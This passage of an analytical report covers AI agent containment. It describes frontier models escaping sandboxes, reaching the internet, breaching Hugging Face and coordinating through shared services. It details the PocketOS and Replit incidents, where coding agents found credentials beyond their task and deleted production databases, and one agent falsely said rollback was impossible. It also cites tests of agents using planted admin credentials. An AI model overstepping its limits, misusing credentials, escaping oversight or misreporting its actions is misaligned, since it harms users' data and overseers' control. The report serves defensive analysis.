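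The September 20 incident showed that gaps remained. Stan reports that OpenAI responded by pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now work with a stored version of the web.

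A stored copy of web pages lets a model practise finding and reading information without sending anything to real sites. A copied page may still contain a valid password, but the model has no connection it could use to log in with it. However, the copy doesn't include changes made to the pages after OpenAI copied them.

The stored web must also be harder to misuse than Artifactory was. Agents could leave messages for one another if they can write to it, and they would have another route to the internet if they can make it fetch a new page. OpenAI's August plan allowed some lower-risk research to use a cached web service with live fetching, after case-by-case review. Such exceptions need close attention because a service built for one group of agents can easily become available to another.

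### Can a sandbox be enough?

OpenAI doesn't expect sandboxes alone to contain its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining them with monitoring, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and alignment work meant to make the models behave well. In its technical report, the company writes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

The strongest evidence for this view may come from OpenAI's attempts to break its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked the offline environment. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Developers can fix the flaws they find through such tests, but they can't know how many remain, and a more capable model may find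 some of them.

There is still a good case for relying heavily on sandboxes. Much of the July incident depended on access that OpenAI had chosen to provide, such as the shared credential and Artifactory's internet connection. The incident therefore doesn't prove that a much stricter sandbox, with no shared services and no outside connection, would fail too.

A completely isolated model would be of little use, though. Researchers have to give it tasks and read its answers, and agents that work for customers usually need access to other systems. Each connection gives the model something to exploit. Developers can remove most of these connections for an evaluation whose files can all go into the container beforehand, but an agent that manages a company's cloud services needs them to do its job.

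Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If an agent can defeat a sandbox and a network filter each in one run out of 100, and the failures are independent, it defeats both in about one run out of 10,000. But if both layers depend on the same package server, one flaw in that server might defeat both, and the risk could be close to one in 100 again. In July, Artifactory was the shared route around otherwise separate controls.

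Training and instructions can reduce the number of agents that try to escape. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and runtime could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. That might not be enough at scale. If one run in ten had attempted an attack before, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about ten attempts in 10,000 runs. If the agents shared a message board, one agent's success could help all the other agents.

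Monitoring can catch some of the attempts that remain. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors after studying this incident, and they may be worse at recognising other kinds of attack. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they didn't act on the one they received on June 27.

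Current evidence suggests that a sandbox can greatly limit the damage from a very capable model, but developers shouldn't treat it as proof that the model is contained. It makes sense to remove every connection the task doesn't need before adding more monitoring, because an agent can't misuse a missing connection while staff decide how to respond to an alert. The remaining connections should give the agent as few permissions as possible, assuming that it will eventually find a way to use all of them.

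## The PocketOS deletion: a token that reached outside the workspace

In April 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face, a coding agent found a credential on its user's computer and used it to delete a company's production database with a single request. The Hugging Face break-in also depended on software flaws, but the deletion required only the credential.

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its database with the hosting provider Railway on a volume, a disk that keeps its contents when the programs using it restart.

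### The deletion and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. Crane described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
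2. It decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool.
4. It used `curl` to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's ID.
5. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking anyone to confirm.

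By Crane's count, this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared too, so PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News, 2026). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full".

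Railway explained the deletion through Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and through its chief executive, Jake Cooper. Its explanation differs from Crane's on three points.

| Point | Crane's first account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full power | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Backups | Railway deleted them with the volume | They looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also had offsite copies |
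| Response | No answer on recovery after more than 30 hours | Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane |

The two response times may both be accurate, but it is unclear when the 30 minutes began. In the first post, Crane described telling Cooper on X about the deletion within ten minutes and quoted a reply. Crane later said that Cooper had acted quickly "the moment he found out". Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours, but according to Crane's post, customers were already working again by then from the old backup, with large gaps in their data.

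### Would a stronger container have helped?

Even a microVM with no exploitable flaws would not have prevented the deletion by itself, because Railway would still have accepted the token. The deletion required three rights, and removing any one of them would have prevented it.

| Right | What it allowed | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Reading the file that held the token | Block the file or keep the token elsewhere |
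| Egress | Sending a request to Railway's API | Block the API's host |
| Token | Deleting a production volume | Use a token that can't delete it |

Cursor already had a sandbox that could limit the first two. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explained before the incident that sandboxed commands could read the user's files, except those the user had excluded, but couldn't use the network. With these settings, the agent could have found the token, but its `curl` command would have failed unless somebody approved running it outside the sandbox. Users could also choose to allow network access automatically, and some models didn't support the sandbox at all. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions whether the sandbox was on.

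Blocking Railway's host is harder if the agent also has to deploy software there. Railway's API receives domain changes and volume deletions at the same address, and both are POST requests. Even Sandlock's rules on host, path and request method couldn't allow one and block the other. A proxy would have to read the body of each request to find the word `volumeDelete`. Masking the token, as Claude Code can, would not have helped if the proxy had inserted the real token into the deletion request.

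Blocking the file would have worked, but Crane would have had to know that it held something dangerous. It is safer to assume that an agent will find any credential it can read, particularly after it has been blocked elsewhere.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, observed this behaviour in tests. They gave agents accounts with few permissions and planted an administrator's credential in a database table. Agents used the credential in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across it. Most of the agents that used it were trying to make a change that their own account didn't allow. The models were small, so the rates may not apply to Claude Opus 4.6. But the result shows why restricting an agent's own account may not be enough if the agent can find a stronger credential.

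### What the token was for and what it could do

Crane intended the token for web domains, but Railway's API checked only what the token allowed. Under the rule for estimating an agent's reach, the token added every volume in every workspace on the account, including production.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token could cover a single environment. Crane was therefore wrong that every token had full power. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

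Crane's complaint was more justified about operations, because the three kinds of token differ in which resources they cover, not in which operations they allow. A token limited to staging would have protected production. But Crane may have needed to manage the production site's domains, and a token for that site's project could apparently still have deleted its volume. Railway also supports OAuth, a login method that lets users grant an outside application specific permissions, but Crane was using the command-line tool.

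Railway later had the same problem with a credential of its own. In October 2026, an attacker stole a credential that was supposed to authorise only building customers' software. According to Railway's November incident report, another internal system accepted it as a trusted client's credential, which let the attacker read records of other builds, including some of their secrets. Railway eventually invalidated every user's sessions and tokens. A credential meant for one job is limited to that job only if every service checks what it is for before accepting it.

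Overly broad access can also go unnoticed for a long time. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team that had turned off approval prompts on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of its agents deleted tables in production. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost data and the team didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. With the same permissions, a different task could have ended like the one at PocketOS.

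### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, during a declared code freeze. *SNARE* (2026) reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. The agent told SaaStr's founder that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases.

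Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether a shared database could cause such a loss. They rebuilt the case with a test suite that recreated a table in the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work erased the real records. Current models did this in about half the sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. Separating the databases therefore removes this danger, but it would not have been enough at PocketOS, which already had a staging environment but also needed separate credentials for staging and production.

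### What a destruction right should specify

A permission to delete something outside the sandbox should specify the resource, the operation, and what happens after the request, because a deletion is much less dangerous if somebody can undo it.

| Question | Crane's token | A narrower right for staging work |
|---|---|---|
| Which resource? | Any volume on the account | One named staging volume |
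| Which operation? | Deletion, among many others | Deletion of the volume, but not its backups |
| Can the customer undo it? | No | Yes |
| For how long? | Not applicable | 48 hours |
| Who else must agree? | Nobody | Nobody for staging, but a second person for production |

An operator can set the deletion rules for a Kubernetes sandbox in the cluster's own settings, but only Railway can set the rules for deleting a Railway volume. The four arrangements below would have had quite different results on April 24.

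**Immediate deletion**, which the API used, suits automated clean-up scripts, which may create and remove many temporary volumes a day. It also stops charges at once and removes private data promptly. But it leaves no time to notice a mistake, and the one at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the incident Railway gave the API the same delay. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so being able to restore the volume would probably have meant a short interruption instead of a lost weekend. But the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend could have noticed too late. A longer delay for production would be safer.

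The delay also has to cover every operation that destroys the same data. Railway's support told a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, that the 48-hour delay applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. If a token can do both, an agent trying to empty a database may choose the operation that nobody can undo.

If Railway had asked a second person to approve the deletion, that person could have refused. The request identified the volume only by a long ID, so Railway would have had to tell the approver that it held the production database. The approver also needs a separate credential. If the API had only required the word "DELETE" in the request, the agent could have supplied it. A reader of The Daily WTF similarly points out that an agent with a broad enough credential can switch off Amazon's deletion protection before it deletes anything.

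Wang and colleagues tested approval with a simulated user who accepted only the actions a task required. The five models caused no harm in 135 sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Real approvers also get tired, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Requiring approval therefore makes sense only for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a production volume.

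**Backups under a different credential** would have limited the loss, though they would not have stopped the deletion. If PocketOS had copied its database every night to storage that the token couldn't reach, it would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that stores backups in a vault separate from the volume and can prevent their deletion.

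Some of Railway's customers already knew about the weakness in its backups. In the months before the incident, a customer called tlonny asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* how to keep backups if somebody wiped the wrong volume, and another customer replied that it didn't seem possible. In August 2026, Railway still stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It recommended logical dumps, which are exported copies of a database's contents, to protect against losing the volume.

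In scripted tests of this kind of mistake on four relational databases, Kaya and colleagues found that the minimum backups recommended by the databases' makers recovered every protected row the mistake had destroyed. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an administrator account that the mistake had created was still there after the recovery.

The same paper describes another deletion in February 2026, when a coding agent destroyed the production database of DataTalks.Club and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support team recovered the data a day later from an internal snapshot. Both companies got their data back because their providers held copies that the agents couldn't delete. But customers can't plan on backups that belong to the provider and that they may not know about. Crane didn't know that Railway had one.

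Delayed deletion and separate backups are the best combination for most companies because neither interrupts normal work. The delay makes common mistakes easy to reverse, and the backups allow recovery when a volume is wiped, the delay has expired or the damage was done through the database itself.

### Who was responsible?

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. The agent had instructions not to guess or take destructive actions, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent admitted breaking its rules and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Cooper partly blamed the agent, calling it a "rogue customer AI".

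The agent clearly went beyond its task, but its confession is weaker evidence of why it did so, since a model can give a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. Wang and colleagues don't accept agents' own accounts as evidence because agents often misreport what they did. The main rule the agent quoted was about destructive Git commands, not requests to a hosting provider, though the rule's purpose was obvious enough.

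The case against the platform is that it let a token created for domain changes delete a production database, with no confirmation and no way for the customer to undo it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) concludes that the boundary around production lacked technical enforcement at two points. The agent could read a token with broad powers, and Railway kept the volume's backups where a call deleting the volume could delete them too.

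An earlier case on Railway supports this view because it involved no AI agent that could have disobeyed instructions. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, a customer posting as aqlong reported that a clean-up program in staging had deleted the production project because it used the same API token. The program had an ordinary bug, and the token let it reach production.

Experiments give the platform's critics some further support. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's message for the rebuilt incidents in which models most often caused harm, but the models still caused harm in 67 to 80 percent of sessions. Across all the rebuilt incidents, differences between situations explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2 percent.

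The choice of model can still matter. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, permanent data loss occurred in 3.0 to 16.8 percent of trials, depending on the model. The range across databases was about as wide. A more careful agent might have stopped at the credential mismatch and asked Crane what to do.

PocketOS was also partly responsible. It left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway had already warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Crane didn't know what the token could do, and Railway accepts that its own design was partly why.

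On balance, the agent was responsible for starting the deletion, but Railway's design had more effect on how much damage it caused. Railway was also in the best position to prevent a repeat. Within days it added the delay to its API, which protects customers equally well from mistakes by an agent, a script or an employee.
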